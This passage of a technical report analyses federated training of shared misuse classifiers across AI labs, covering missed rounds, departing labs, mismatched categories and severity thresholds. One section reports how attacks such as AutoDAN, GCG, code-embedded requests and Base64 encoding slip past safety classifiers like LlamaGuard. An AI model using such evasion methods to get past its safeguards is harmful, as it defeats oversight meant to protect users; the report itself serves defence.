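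*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2025) gives the general rule for a server that averages without knowing the attendance probabilities. A lab's share of a round is 1/*m* if it is one of *m* labs present and zero if it is absent, and its effective weight is its average share over all rounds. If five labs always attend and a sixth attends half the time, the sixth has a weight of 1/12 instead of 1/6. If the sixth still attended half the time, but with only one other lab present each time, its weight would be 1/4.

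For convex losses, Rahimi and Kalogerias prove that the error on this reweighted objective falls in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* rounds. The proof requires attendance probabilities to stay the same in every round. In their experiments, plain averaging outperformed a version that used known attendance weights. But they judged both by the reweighted objective, which gives less weight to participants who are rarely present, so the result doesn't show that plain averaging is better for labs that had agreed on equal weights.

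### One absence among six

Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FedVARP*, split FedAvg's error into gradient noise, partial participation and client drift. Their analysis has the server pick *M* of *N* participants at random. With the step sizes they choose and *K* local steps per round, the three parts shrink over *T* rounds as follows:

| Source of error | Shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|
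| Gradient noise | 1/√(*MKT*) |
| Partial participation | √(*K*/(*MT*)) |
| Client drift | 1/*T* |

Participation dominates. It exceeds gradient noise by a factor of *K*, apart from constants, and it falls much more slowly than drift.

This ranking may not hold for labs. The full participation term contains the factor (*N* − *M*)/(*M*(*N* − 1)), which is zero when everyone takes part. It is about 0.2 when 5 of 250 participants take part, as in the paper's image experiments, and 0.04 when five of six labs do. A federation of labs that rarely miss rounds therefore starts with less of this error than a typical federation of phones.

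However, each absence matters far more among six labs than among 1,000 phones. With 999 of the 1,000 phones present, the factor is about 0.000001. If participants differ from one another to the same degree in both federations, one missing lab adds about 40,000 times as much of this error as one missing phone.

A missed round matters more with a few labs than with thousands of phones, especially when one lab holds most examples of a category. Other phones can replace a missing one, but if one lab holds 90% of the labelled romance scams, any round it misses has only a tenth of the usual romance scam examples.

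The shared model can also quickly lose what it has learned. Suppose five labs have an optimum of 0 for some parameter and the sixth, which sees the scams, has an optimum of 100. With equal weights and curvatures, the best shared value is 16.7. If the sixth lab misses one round of ten local steps of size 0.1, the value falls to 5.8, and after a second missed round it falls to 2.0. With one local step per round, a single absence lowers the value only to 15, but rounds are more frequent, so a lab that is offline for a day misses more of them.

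### Remembered updates

The most direct remedy is to reuse an absent lab's last update. FedVARP, the method that Jhunjhunwala and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. The server stores the latest update from every lab.
2. The labs that attend train and send new updates, as in FedAvg.
3. For each attending lab, the server subtracts the stored update from the new one, and it averages these differences.
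4. It adds the average of all the stored updates, including those of absent labs, and applies the total to the model.
5. It replaces the stored updates of the labs that attended.

In the two-lab example with ten local steps, when the model is at 50, lab A's update is −32.6 and lab B's is +32.6. If lab B misses the round, FedAvg moves the model to 17.4. FedVARP leaves it at 50, because lab A's update matches its stored one and the two stored updates average to zero.

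In the experiment with 250 participants, FedVARP reached 50% accuracy in fewer than 536 rounds, while FedAvg took 1,158. The proof for FedVARP covers only uniform random selection of participants. In the noiseless two-lab example, FedVARP also settles at 50 when the labs participate at unequal rates, but this doesn't guarantee a similar result for a neural network.

Storage is an obstacle with many phones but not with six labs, whose stored updates would take about 12 gigabytes for a classifier with a billion parameters. Having only six labs also makes an older method, MIFA, more practical. MIFA gives stored and new updates equal weight and requires every participant to take part in the first round. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call that requirement unrealistic for many federations, but six companies could schedule it. The server must hold each lab's update separately, which is a greater problem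 for labs because it conflicts with showing the server only the sum of the updates.

### Weights corrected for attendance

*A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (Wang and Ji, 2023) proposes FedAU, which needs no stored updates. Each lab records the gaps between the rounds it attends and multiplies its next update by the average gap. The server adds up the updates and divides by the total number of labs, including those that were absent. A lab that attends half the rounds has an average gap of 2, so its updates count double. In the two-lab example, this brings the expected result back to 50.

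An unusually long gap early in training could inflate a lab's weight, so FedAU has a cutoff. When a gap reaches the cutoff, the lab records it and starts counting again. A low cutoff keeps the weights steady but leaves some bias. For instance, if the cutoff is five, a lab that attends every tenth round records only gaps of five, so it gets half the influence it should have.

Large weights can make the shared model overshoot even when they are correct on average. Suppose lab B attends one round in ten and has a weight of 10. If the shared model is at 50 and both labs take ten local steps, the next round moves it to about 197, far beyond either lab's optimum. With one local step, it moves to 72.5. FedAU therefore needs small or few local steps when attendance is very uneven. Its advantage over FedVARP is that the server needs only the sum of the updates, because each lab multiplies its own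 update by its weight before sending it.

Labs could avoid much of this by agreeing on attendance in advance. *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation* (Wang and Ji, 2022) shows that participants don't have to join every round or all join the same rounds. If they all participate equally within each window of *P* rounds, training can approach a point where the overall gradient is zero. In the paper's version of FedAvg, the server adds up the changes over a window and multiplies the total by a constant. A contract could set the window at, say, ten rounds and let a lab that misses two early rounds make them up later in the same window.

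Labs often miss several rounds in a row, for example during a long outage. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models such patterns as a Markov chain, in which the chance of attending depends on attendance in recent rounds. It finds that participation becomes more equal when participants must wait a minimum number of rounds before attending again. Suppose one of three labs attends each round, and their willingness to attend is in the ratio 6:3:1. Without a waiting rule, they supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the updates. If each must sit out one round after attending, the shares become 44%, 39% and 17%. If each must sit out two, they take equal turns. The rule suits phones better than labs, because it excludes labs that are ready to train.

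### Attendance that changes over time

A lab's past attendance predicts its future attendance poorly if its circumstances change. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, note that the analysis of FedAU assumes fixed attendance rates. They used FedAvg to train a model to recognise house numbers across 100 participants whose availability rose and fell in waves. Larger waves cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in one setting. Some of that loss may come from lower attendance overall, because the formula for availability also reduces average attendance from 9% to 5% when the waves are larger.

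Their earlier paper proposes FedPBC, in which the server returns the new average only to the labs that attended the round. An absent lab keeps training its own copy and brings it to the next round it attends. This prevents the labs that attend often from overwriting the others' progress. The proof requires every lab to keep training throughout and to have at least a fixed minimum probability of connecting in each round. FedPBC might suit a lab that is allowed to train but temporarily forbidden to send anything. However, labs would hold different models between the rounds they attend, so the same score could mean different things at different labs.

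The 2026 paper's method, FedSWE, lets labs stop training while they are away and allows the probability of attendance to fall to zero in some rounds. When a lab returns, the method partly makes up for the missed work without running all the missed steps, and it smooths the shared model with a moving average. The proof still requires a minimum average attendance in every window of rounds, and absences that are independent across labs and rounds. A court order or cloud outage that affects several labs at once violates the independence condition. Xiang and colleagues report gains in experiments with correlated absences too, but their theory does not cover that case.

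Unlike these corrections, FOCUS, proposed by Ying and colleagues, reaches the exact optimum with a fixed step size. Participating labs download the model and send back information about their gradients, which the server adds instead of averaging, so a lab that participates alone does not take on the absent labs' weight. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the loss is strongly convex or satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only at a minimum. Each lab's probability of participating may be unknown, but it must be fixed and above zero, so "arbitrary participation" in the paper's title does not include a lab that leaves for good. The main result also assumes exact gradients, though a separate variant handles noisy ones.

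### Giving more weight to high losses

A different approach ignores attendance and looks for data that the model handles badly. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, minimise a mixture of the average loss and the average over the worst share *α* of training batches, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. Each lab keeps one extra number, a loss cutoff *β*, and a setting *m* between 0 and 1 determines how much the worst batches count. Local training then has three steps:

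1. The lab computes the loss on a batch.
2. If the loss is below *β*, it multiplies the gradient by 1 − *m*. Otherwise it multiplies the gradient by 1 − *m* + *m*/*α*.
3. It lowers *β* slightly after an easy batch and raises it after a hard one, so that about a share *α* of batches ends up above the cutoff.

The server averages the models and cutoffs of the labs that take part in the round. With *m* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, a hard batch counts 11 times as much as an easy one. A category that appears only at a lab that rarely takes part tends to have a high loss, so it gets more weight whenever that lab does.

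Rahimi and Kalogerias tested this on images with 30 participants, three of whom took part in each round. Each participant had at most two kinds of image. In the skewed setting, the three participants with the rarest kinds seldom took part. The table shows percentage test accuracy after 10,000 rounds.

| Method | FashionMNIST, equal attendance | FashionMNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, equal attendance | CIFAR-10, skewed |
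|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 75.08 | 61.82 | 51.43 | 50.61 |
| FedProx | 75.11 | 61.82 | 52.18 | 50.25 |
| SCAFFOLD | 84.24 | 77.36 | 51.21 | 50.57 |
| FedeRage | 83.99 | 83.95 | 57.41 | 56.34 |

With skewed attendance, FedAvg lost 13 points on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but less than one point on CIFAR-10. FedProx did not help, because it limits how far a participant's model moves, not how often that participant is counted. FedeRage lost almost nothing on FashionMNIST and about one point on CIFAR-10.

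The convergence proof requires convex losses and an attendance pattern that stays the same over time. Its error bound grows by the factor 1 − *m* + *m*/*α*, which is 5.5 in the example above. The method also does not restore the weights that labs agreed on. If two labs have an optimum of 0 and a third has 100, equal weights give 33, whereas minimising only the worst loss gives 50. A further danger for misuse classifiers is that FedeRage would also give extra weight to conversations that have a high loss because a reviewer mislabelled them or because labs disagree about the rule.

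### When absence depends on the data

All these proofs assume that a lab's data is fixed. If a lab skips rounds because of what its users are doing, the data from the rounds it joins is a biased sample of its traffic, and counting those rounds cannot show what the missing data contained.

Suppose lab B's optimum is 40 in ordinary weeks and 100 during incidents, which occupy one week in five. Its average is 52, and with lab A at 0 the best shared value is 26. If lab B withdraws during every incident, FedAvg settles at 16. FedAU multiplies lab B's updates by 1.25 to correct for its observed participation rate of 80%, which raises the result to 20. The remaining gap exists because lab B never sent an update computed from the incidents.

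Whatever averaging method the labs use, a lab that returns after an incident can still train on the conversations it logged while it was away, unless it had to delete them or never kept them. The agreement could require each returning lab to include that period in its training data. The other labs would then still learn about the incident, though late.

### After a lab leaves

Remembered updates work worst when a lab leaves permanently, because a stored update does not change as the model moves. If lab B leaves the two-lab federation after the first round, FedVARP still applies, in every later round, the large update towards 100 that it stored when the model was at 0. Lab A's updates balance it only when the model reaches 100, so lab A ends up with a model fitted entirely to lab B.

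Leaving later is less harmful but still causes errors. If lab B leaves when the model has settled at 50, its stored update keeps the model there. If lab A's optimum then moves from 0 to 20, the model would move to 60 with lab B present. With lab B's frozen update, it moves to 70, because that update doesn't shrink as the model approaches lab B's optimum, as a real one would.

*Towards Flexible Device Participation in Federated Learning* (2020) finds that keeping a departed device in the training objective leaves a permanent error, while dropping it causes an immediate jump in the error bound, which then shrinks as training approaches the optimum for the remaining devices. The better choice depends on how much training is left, so a classifier in continuous use should eventually drop the departed lab. *Towards Heterogeneous Clients with Elastic Federated Learning* (2021) adds that there is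 more reason to drop a participant the earlier it leaves. In federations without a central server, *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) finds that keeping a lost participant's last model often hurts performance significantly, but forgetting the participant loses whatever only it could have contributed.

A phone that leaves federated training can reasonably be dropped because the model no longer has to serve it, but people who used a departed lab's models for scams may continue elsewhere, so their conversations still matter to the remaining labs. The departed lab's last saved update is a poor substitute for those conversations, and the lab may have a legal right to demand that its contribution stop counting. It seems best to let saved updates expire after a few missed rounds and to have the remaining labs look for their own examples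 of the categories they have lost.

One experiment suggests that losing a lab would often do little harm. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* (2021) trained a model across ten vaccine manufacturers to find mentions of side effects in text, then removed one manufacturer at a time. When the first left, the others' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 0 to 2.1 points. A few manufacturers with very little data had the largest losses, and no single departure had a disproportionate effect on overall accuracy. But all ten were looking for the same kind of thing, and a lab that holds most examples of a misuse category would be harder to replace.

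### What a missed month costs

The damage from an absence also depends on how fast misuse changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, an average increase of about 0.6 percentage points a month.

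Retraining weekly or monthly prevented nearly all of this. In the last month of data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign prompts, the detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged detector caught 94.5%. When attacks change this gradually, a lab can miss a month and then return with very little effect on the federation's detection rate.

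These detectors learned from their own labels after the first month. A lab whose reviewers are busy with an incident could do the same and send an update based on automatic labels instead of missing the round. This works only if the detector is already good when self-training begins. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of benign prompts, compared with 98.0% for one that never retrained. Self-training also made a detector worse when Piet and colleagues trained only a last layer on a fixed language model, the setup in which the theory of federated averaging is strongest. That detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 96.4% without retraining and 99.9% with human labels.

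Missing a round does much more harm when attacks change suddenly. Piet and colleagues also tested their retrained detector on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from its training data. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the safety classifier LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts, 50% after an attack called SmartGPT had rewritten them, 20% when the request was hidden in program code, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. If the only lab that has seen such an attack misses a monthly round, every other lab may catch very little of it that month.

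Detectors may not age as slowly today as they did in *JailbreaksOverTime*. The prompts in the study date from 2023, and people wrote them by hand. The study also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of a ban.

A federation could therefore hold some rounds in response to events, in addition to its regular ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail, used on one company's traffic, that is updated when a new jailbreak is confirmed or a category of harm is found that it doesn't cover. The paper follows six such rounds. Monitors can signal when a round is needed. The one in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) signals when incoming attacks have changed enough to justify recalibration. Another, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*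 (2026), detected a switch to real jailbreak prompts in 17 of 20 tests, after 32.6 steps on average, though the researchers chose when the switch happened. An extra round helps only if the lab that saw the new attack attends, so a rule on attendance during incidents would help the federation more than perfect attendance in quiet months.

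## When labs use different misuse categories

Even a lab that takes part in every training round can make the shared classifier less accurate if it labels conversations "benign" without having checked them for a given type of misuse. The classifier's scores for that misuse can then be too low for any lab to act on, including a lab that labelled it correctly. Labs can prevent most of these errors without adopting identical categories, but each must record which categories it has checked.

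### How published categories differ

OpenAI and Meta each offer outside developers a classifier for harmful content and publish its categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines 13. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, project-free-llama's copy of Meta's model card, defines the 14 used by Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 4. These public lists show how hard it is to match categories between companies, though the companies' internal lists may differ.

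| Content | OpenAI's category | Llama Guard 4's category |
|---|---|---|
| False information about how to vote | None | Elections |
| Encouraging self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| Sexual content about a child | Sexual/minors, within Sexual | Child Sexual Exploitation |
| Insulting a private individual | Harassment | No general category |
| Instructions for hacking | Illicit | Non-Violent Crimes |

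Self-harm is easy to match across the two lists because the definitions are nearly the same, though the names differ. OpenAI's list has no category for elections, so labels based on it can't be used to train a classifier to detect false voting instructions. OpenAI and Llama Guard both put hacking in a broader category, but those categories differ. Llama Guard's "non-violent crimes" also includes theft, threats and scams, so a conversation with that label may not be about hacking. OpenAI's list may not cover a romance scam, because "illicit" covers advice or instructions for illicit acts and an affectionate message to a victim contains neither.

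A translation table between labs' category lists helps only partly. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) matched the categories of classifiers from Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to its own list of six. Amazon's "insults" and OpenAI's "harassment" both became "insults", but four of Llama Guard 4's categories (specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections) had no counterpart. OpenAI's category for threatening harassment became "violence", while Llama Guard's non-violent crimes, which include threats, became "misconduct". If two labs used this table to merge their data, they would train the classifier to label similar threats differently.

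These differences affect what classifiers catch. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policies in eight fields and tested 19 classifiers on them. OpenAI's text moderation tool had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 on both finance and law, while IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) scored 90.4 on finance and 80.2 on law. Kang and colleagues also point out that the same category name, such as "privacy violation", can mean different things on social media and in a personnel department.

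### Merging lists and relabelling data

Writing a common list of categories is less work than making the labs' existing labels fit it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of text and images, has 15 categories and 55 subcategories that draw on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, among other sources. Labs could start from a list like this, but their existing labels would not match its categories.

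Merging datasets that use different categories can require a lot of relabelling. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine safety datasets with 32,460 samples. They matched similar categories to get a list of 19, then reduced it to 15 by merging categories that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Carrying over the old labels caused mismatches, so they relabelled every sample.

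Mo and colleagues had three language models label each sample independently, and accepted the labels only if all three agreed on whether the sample was unsafe and on every category it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 samples (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327. At the same rate, a lab with a million labelled conversations would need about 380,000 human decisions. The real number would probably be lower, because about half of the samples were unsafe, while most ordinary traffic is harmless.

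A federation could not copy this procedure exactly. The three models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab that used all of them would send its users' conversations to rivals. The lab could use its own model and open ones instead, but it would lose some of the protection that mixing providers gave against any one provider's biases.

Labs can avoid much of the relabelling when one category lies entirely inside another. Hacking falls within Llama Guard's definition of non-violent crime, so a conversation labelled "no" for non-violent crime is also a "no" for hacking. Only the conversations labelled "yes" need to be checked again. If 1 in 100 of a million conversations is a "yes", that means relabelling 10,000. In the other direction, every "yes" for hacking is also a "yes" for non-violent crime. When the old list has no broader category containing the new one, as with elections and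 OpenAI's list, labs have to label every conversation again.

Retraining on common labels greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe samples rose from 70% to 88.2%, and its average F1 score on the 15 categories rose from 3.9 to 68.8. On two datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training, the F1 score was only 28.9, even though the same process had produced the labels. A common list of categories therefore does not remove the differences in traffic between labs.

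### What averaging does to conflicting labels

Suppose the labs skip this work and train one "misuse" output on whatever labels they have. For a text *x*, let *r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) be the share of lab *k*'s labelled conversations that consist of *x*, and let *v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) be the probability that lab *k* labels it as a violation. With *p*<sub>k</sub> as the lab's weight in the federation, the part of the overall log loss that depends on the score *s* for this text is

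−Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) × [*v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) log *s* + (1 − *v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)) log(1 − *s*)]

The lowest point is where the derivative with respect to *s* is zero:

Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)*v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) / *s* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)(1 − *v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)) / (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s*(*x*) = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)*v*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) / Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)

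The score is an average of the labs' label probabilities, with each lab counted in proportion to its weight and to how often it sees the text. The formula holds if training reaches the optimum and the classifier can score this text independently of others. A real classifier gives similar texts similar scores, so it learns a smoothed version of these averages.

Suppose five labs have equal weights and see a certain romance scam equally often. One lab always labels it as a violation, and the other four count it as benign because they have no such category. The score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, no lab would act on the scam, although the first lab's own classifier would have scored it close to 1.

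The score also depends on facts that have nothing to do with the text:

| Situation | Score for the same scam |
|---|---|
| One lab in five labels it | 0.2 |
| The labelling lab sees it four times as often as each other lab | 0.5 |
| A second lab adds the category | 0.4 |
| The labelling lab attends only half the rounds | 0.1 |
| The labelling lab leaves | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the scam in the first row, but it would not solve the problem in general. A borderline text that only the labelling lab sees, and that its reviewers flag half the time, scores 0.5, while an obvious scam that all five labs see scores 0.2. These scores rank the two texts in the wrong order, so any threshold low enough to catch the obvious scam would also flag the borderline text.

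If the labs are weighted by data size, pooling the conversations would give the same result, so federated learning is not the cause. With that weighting, *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is proportional to the number of copies of the text at lab *k*, and the score is the fraction of all copies labelled as violations. The formula also applies when labs share a category but disagree about what belongs in it. This can happen with the "controversial" texts that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard treats as unsafe in one mode and safe in another (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

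### Outputs that labs can skip

The first remedy is to give the classifier a separate yes/no output for each category. Many classifiers instead use a softmax, which divides a total probability of 1 among the categories, so raising one lowers the others. A softmax suits texts with exactly one label, but 35% of the unsafe samples in Mo and colleagues' dataset violated several categories. With separate outputs, a conversation can score high for both fraud and hacking, and a lab can train one output without labels for the others.

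The second remedy is a masked loss, which leaves out every category that a lab does not label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Alignment for Non-identical Client Class Sets*, use this form for texts that can have several labels:

loss = −Σ [*y*<sub>c</sub> log *s*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>c</sub>) log(1 − *s*<sub>c</sub>)], summed only over the categories *c* that the lab labels

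Here *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". The four labs without a romance scam category now contribute nothing to that output's loss, so the score that minimizes the loss for the scam is 1 instead of 0.2.

For this to work, each lab must be able to mark a record "yes", "no" or "not checked" for every category. If a lab starts looking for romance scams in June, its "benign" conversations from May should count as "not checked" for scams, though they may still be valid "no" examples for malware. Otherwise the old records will lower the score, as the other labs' records did.

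The third remedy is for the server to average each output's parameters only over the labs that label its category, and to average the rest of the network over all labs as usual. With a masked loss, the four labs that skip the scam output return its parameters unchanged. If the fifth lab moves one of these parameters by 10, an ordinary average moves it by 2, while the per-category average moves it by 10. The main benefit in this case is faster training. Per-category averaging can also prevent an error if the labs use AdamW. AdamW shrinks parameters slightly at every step, so labs that skip an output would otherwise keep pulling its parameters towards zero.

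Labs still need the masked loss when the server averages parameters separately for each category. If a lab trains on false "no" labels, the server can discard that lab's parameters for the scam output, but the labels will already have affected the rest of the lab's network.

Deng, Luo and Chen (2023), in *Scale Federated Learning for Label Set Mismatch in Medical Image Classification*, measured the effect of changing how the server averages. They divided chest X-rays among eight participants, each of which labelled three of 14 findings. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUC was 0.710 with ordinary FedAvg, 0.760 with per-category averaging, and 0.807 when every participant had all the labels. Per-category averaging therefore closed about half the gap between ordinary FedAvg and training with all the labels. A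 more complex method, which also filled in missing labels using the model's high-confidence predictions, reached 0.791.

Zhang and colleagues also tested text. They divided news articles among eight participants, each labelling three of eight topics. Their method, FedAlign, uses the names of the categories to place related ones near each other and to guess missing labels. It had an F1 score of 83.8, compared with 78.5 for FedAvg. On clinical notes, where ten participants labelled entirely separate sets of medical codes, the F1 score rose only from 35.0 to 38.0. Misuse categories also have informative names, but the guesses could be wrong when two labs use the same name for different things.

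### When labs keep their categories private

A lab may not want its rivals to know its categories, since a new one could reveal what it is investigating. Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, compare two arrangements. With public label sets, every participant knows the full list. With private label sets, each knows only its own labels, and only the server knows them all. Their version of FedAvg for private label sets repeats four steps:

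1. The server sends each participant the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into features, and the output parameters for that participant's labels only.
2. The participant trains both on its own data and returns them.
3. The server averages the encoders over all participants.
4. For each label, the server averages the output parameters over the participants that have it, in proportion to their numbers of examples.

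This method uses a softmax, so each participant divides a probability of 1 among its own labels. Averaging models that divide it among different labels may look unsound, but Breitholtz and colleagues show that it works if labelling is *subset-consistent*:

*P*<sub>k</sub>(*y* | *x*, *y* ∈ *Y*<sub>k</sub>) = *P*(*y* | *x*, *y* ∈ *Y*<sub>k</sub>)

*Y*<sub>k</sub> is participant *k*'s label set, and *P* without a subscript is the distribution for the whole federation. The condition means that a participant with fewer labels must keep the ratios between the probabilities of the labels it has. For example, suppose a text has probabilities of 0.6 for fraud, 0.3 for malware and 0.1 for harassment. A lab with only fraud and malware should assign them 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps the ratio of 2 to 1.

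The proof relies on a softmax dividing every label's value by the same total. When a participant considers only some of the labels, that total cancels and the ratios stay the same. The output parameters that are best for the whole federation are therefore also best for each participant, and averaging unbiased estimates of them gives another unbiased estimate. The proof assumes that the encoder is already optimal and that a softmax can represent the true probabilities.

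Breitholtz and colleagues also state that perfect classifiers from all participants can be combined into a perfect shared one if together they cover every label. However, the label sets must also overlap. If one lab distinguishes only fraud from malware and another only harassment from self-harm, their two probability ratios don't determine whether fraud is more likely than harassment. A third lab that labels both malware and harassment would supply the missing ratio.

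The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which have ten classes each. Every participant had 2,000 images from between two and ten classes, and training ran for 100 rounds, with ten repetitions. Accuracy fell substantially when participants had fewer classes, even though the number of images stayed the same. The adapted FedAvg, which keeps label sets private, performed about as well as the standard version did with public label sets.

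Breitholtz and colleagues also tried adjusting the shared classifier on the server so that its predictions matched the participants' more closely. On CIFAR-10 with private labels, the adjusted classifier was more accurate than the adapted FedAvg, but its accuracy varied more between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the adjustment gave no improvement. It needs unlabelled examples on the server, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Fashion-MNIST. Labs could not supply user conversations for this, so they would need public or synthetic ones.

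### Why "benign" breaks the assumption

Every lab has a "benign" label, but it is not a reliable way to connect the labs' label sets. It means "none of the categories on our list", so its meaning changes with the list.

Suppose that, across the whole federation, a message has probabilities of 0.6 for romance scam, 0.2 for phishing and 0.2 for benign. A second lab has only the labels "phishing" and "benign". Under subset consistency, it should keep the 1 to 1 ratio between them and assign each 0.5. But its reviewers label romance scams "benign", so it assigns 0.2 to phishing and 0.8 to benign. That ratio is 1 to 4, which violates the assumption. When the server averages the output parameters for "benign", it mixes in what the second lab learned from romance scams.

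The experiments by Breitholtz and colleagues do not test this problem, because each participant had images only from the classes it labelled. A real lab's user conversations can include romance scams even if the lab has no category for them.

A federation can avoid the problem by training a separate yes/no output for each misuse category and no "benign" output. A conversation is then benign for a given lab if it scores below that lab's threshold in every category the lab prohibits. Two labs can therefore reach different verdicts on the same conversation without giving the classifier contradictory labels.

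### Results as more categories go missing

Mahanipour and Khamfroush (2026), in *One Round Is All You Need*, tested what happens as participants lack labels for more categories. They divided chest X-rays, rather than conversations, among eight participants. Each participant lacked labels for one, three, five or seven of the eight possible findings. FedAvg treated the missing labels as "no". The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of positives caught and the percentage of negatives correctly cleared. A classifier that labels everything "no" scores 50.

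| Method | 1 missing | 3 missing | 5 missing | 7 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.29 | 59.58 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| FedIRM | 65.41 | 64.83 | 63.74 | 59.69 |
| Per-category method | 69.69 | 69.09 | 68.97 | 68.50 |

FedAvg's collapse is consistent with the averaging formula. With three labels missing, about five of the eight participants label each finding, so a clear positive would score about 0.625 if their data are similar. With five missing, only about three participants label each finding, and the score would fall to about 0.375, below the usual threshold of 0.5. FedAvg's AUC with five missing labels was still 63.63%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the classifier could rank the images to some extent, but its scores were too low to flag any.

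FedIRM, the best of the earlier methods tested, has participants exchange information about how the findings relate to one another. Mahanipour and Khamfroush's per-category method needs only one round of communication. Each participant runs its images through the same fixed network and sends the server numerical summaries of the resulting features and labels. For each finding, the server adds up the summaries from the participants that label it and fits a linear model by solving one system of linear equations. The result is the same as fitting the model to those participants' combined data, so there is no client drift.

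The method leads partly because it skips missing labels and partly because it gives positive and negative examples equal total weight, which matters when most images are negative. FedAvg might have done better with the same balancing.

Guessing the missing labels did not help here. In an optional second round, participants used the first classifier to guess their missing labels, and with seven labels missing, balanced accuracy fell from 68.50 to 65.96. Deng and colleagues had more success with guessed labels, so a federation would need to test this step on its own categories.

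The X-ray results probably understate the difficulty for misuse classifiers. Hospitals largely agree on what pneumonia is, while labs define misuse categories differently. People who misuse a model may also change their wording to avoid detection. Finally, the X-ray test images came from the same collection as the training images, whereas one lab's traffic can look quite different from another's.

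That difference matters most for a category that only one lab labels. Leaving the other labs' false "no" labels out of training also removes their correct ones. If the lab that labels romance scams mainly serves programmers, its training data may contain few examples of innocent romantic role-play. At a lab with 100,000 such conversations a day, wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 1,000 false flags daily. Before acting on an output trained at another lab, a lab should label a random sample of its own conversations for that category and add both the "yes" and "no" labels to its training data.

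## When labs draw the line in different places

Labs that use the same category can still disagree about how serious a case must be before it counts. One lab may act when a user asks for a fake dating profile, while another waits until the user drafts a message asking a victim for money. Whether one classifier can serve both labs depends on whether they apply their thresholds to its scores after training or to the labels before training.

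### Thresholds outside and inside the labels

A threshold applied after training leaves the shared model untouched, so a lab can move its own without affecting the others.

Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model block some requests that it would prefer to allow. It made this "safety margin" wider than for earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests but lets fewer dangerous ones through. If a threshold sets the margin, other labs could share the classifier and choose a narrower margin.

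Where a lab draws the line changes the shared model if that line is built into the training labels, as it is when the lab trains on records of its past enforcement. If the lab blocked only severe cases, milder ones appear in its records as "benign". A classifier trained on those records gives a mild scam nearly the same score as a cake recipe, so lowering the threshold later will not separate them.

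One lab's enforcement records can also reflect several different lines. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared systems on content it described as needing little or no moderation. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A lab that used its models' refusals as labels would therefore move its line whenever it replaced a model, even if its written policy stayed the same.

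### Two labs, two lines

Suppose every text has a severity between 0 and 1 on which two labs agree. Lab A labels everything above 0.5 as misuse, and lab B labels everything above 0.8. The labs have equal weights and the same traffic. Since the best score for a text is a weighted average of the labs' labels, the shared classifier learns three levels:

| Severity | Lab A's label | Lab B's label | Shared score |
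|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Benign | Benign | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Misuse | Benign | 0.5 |
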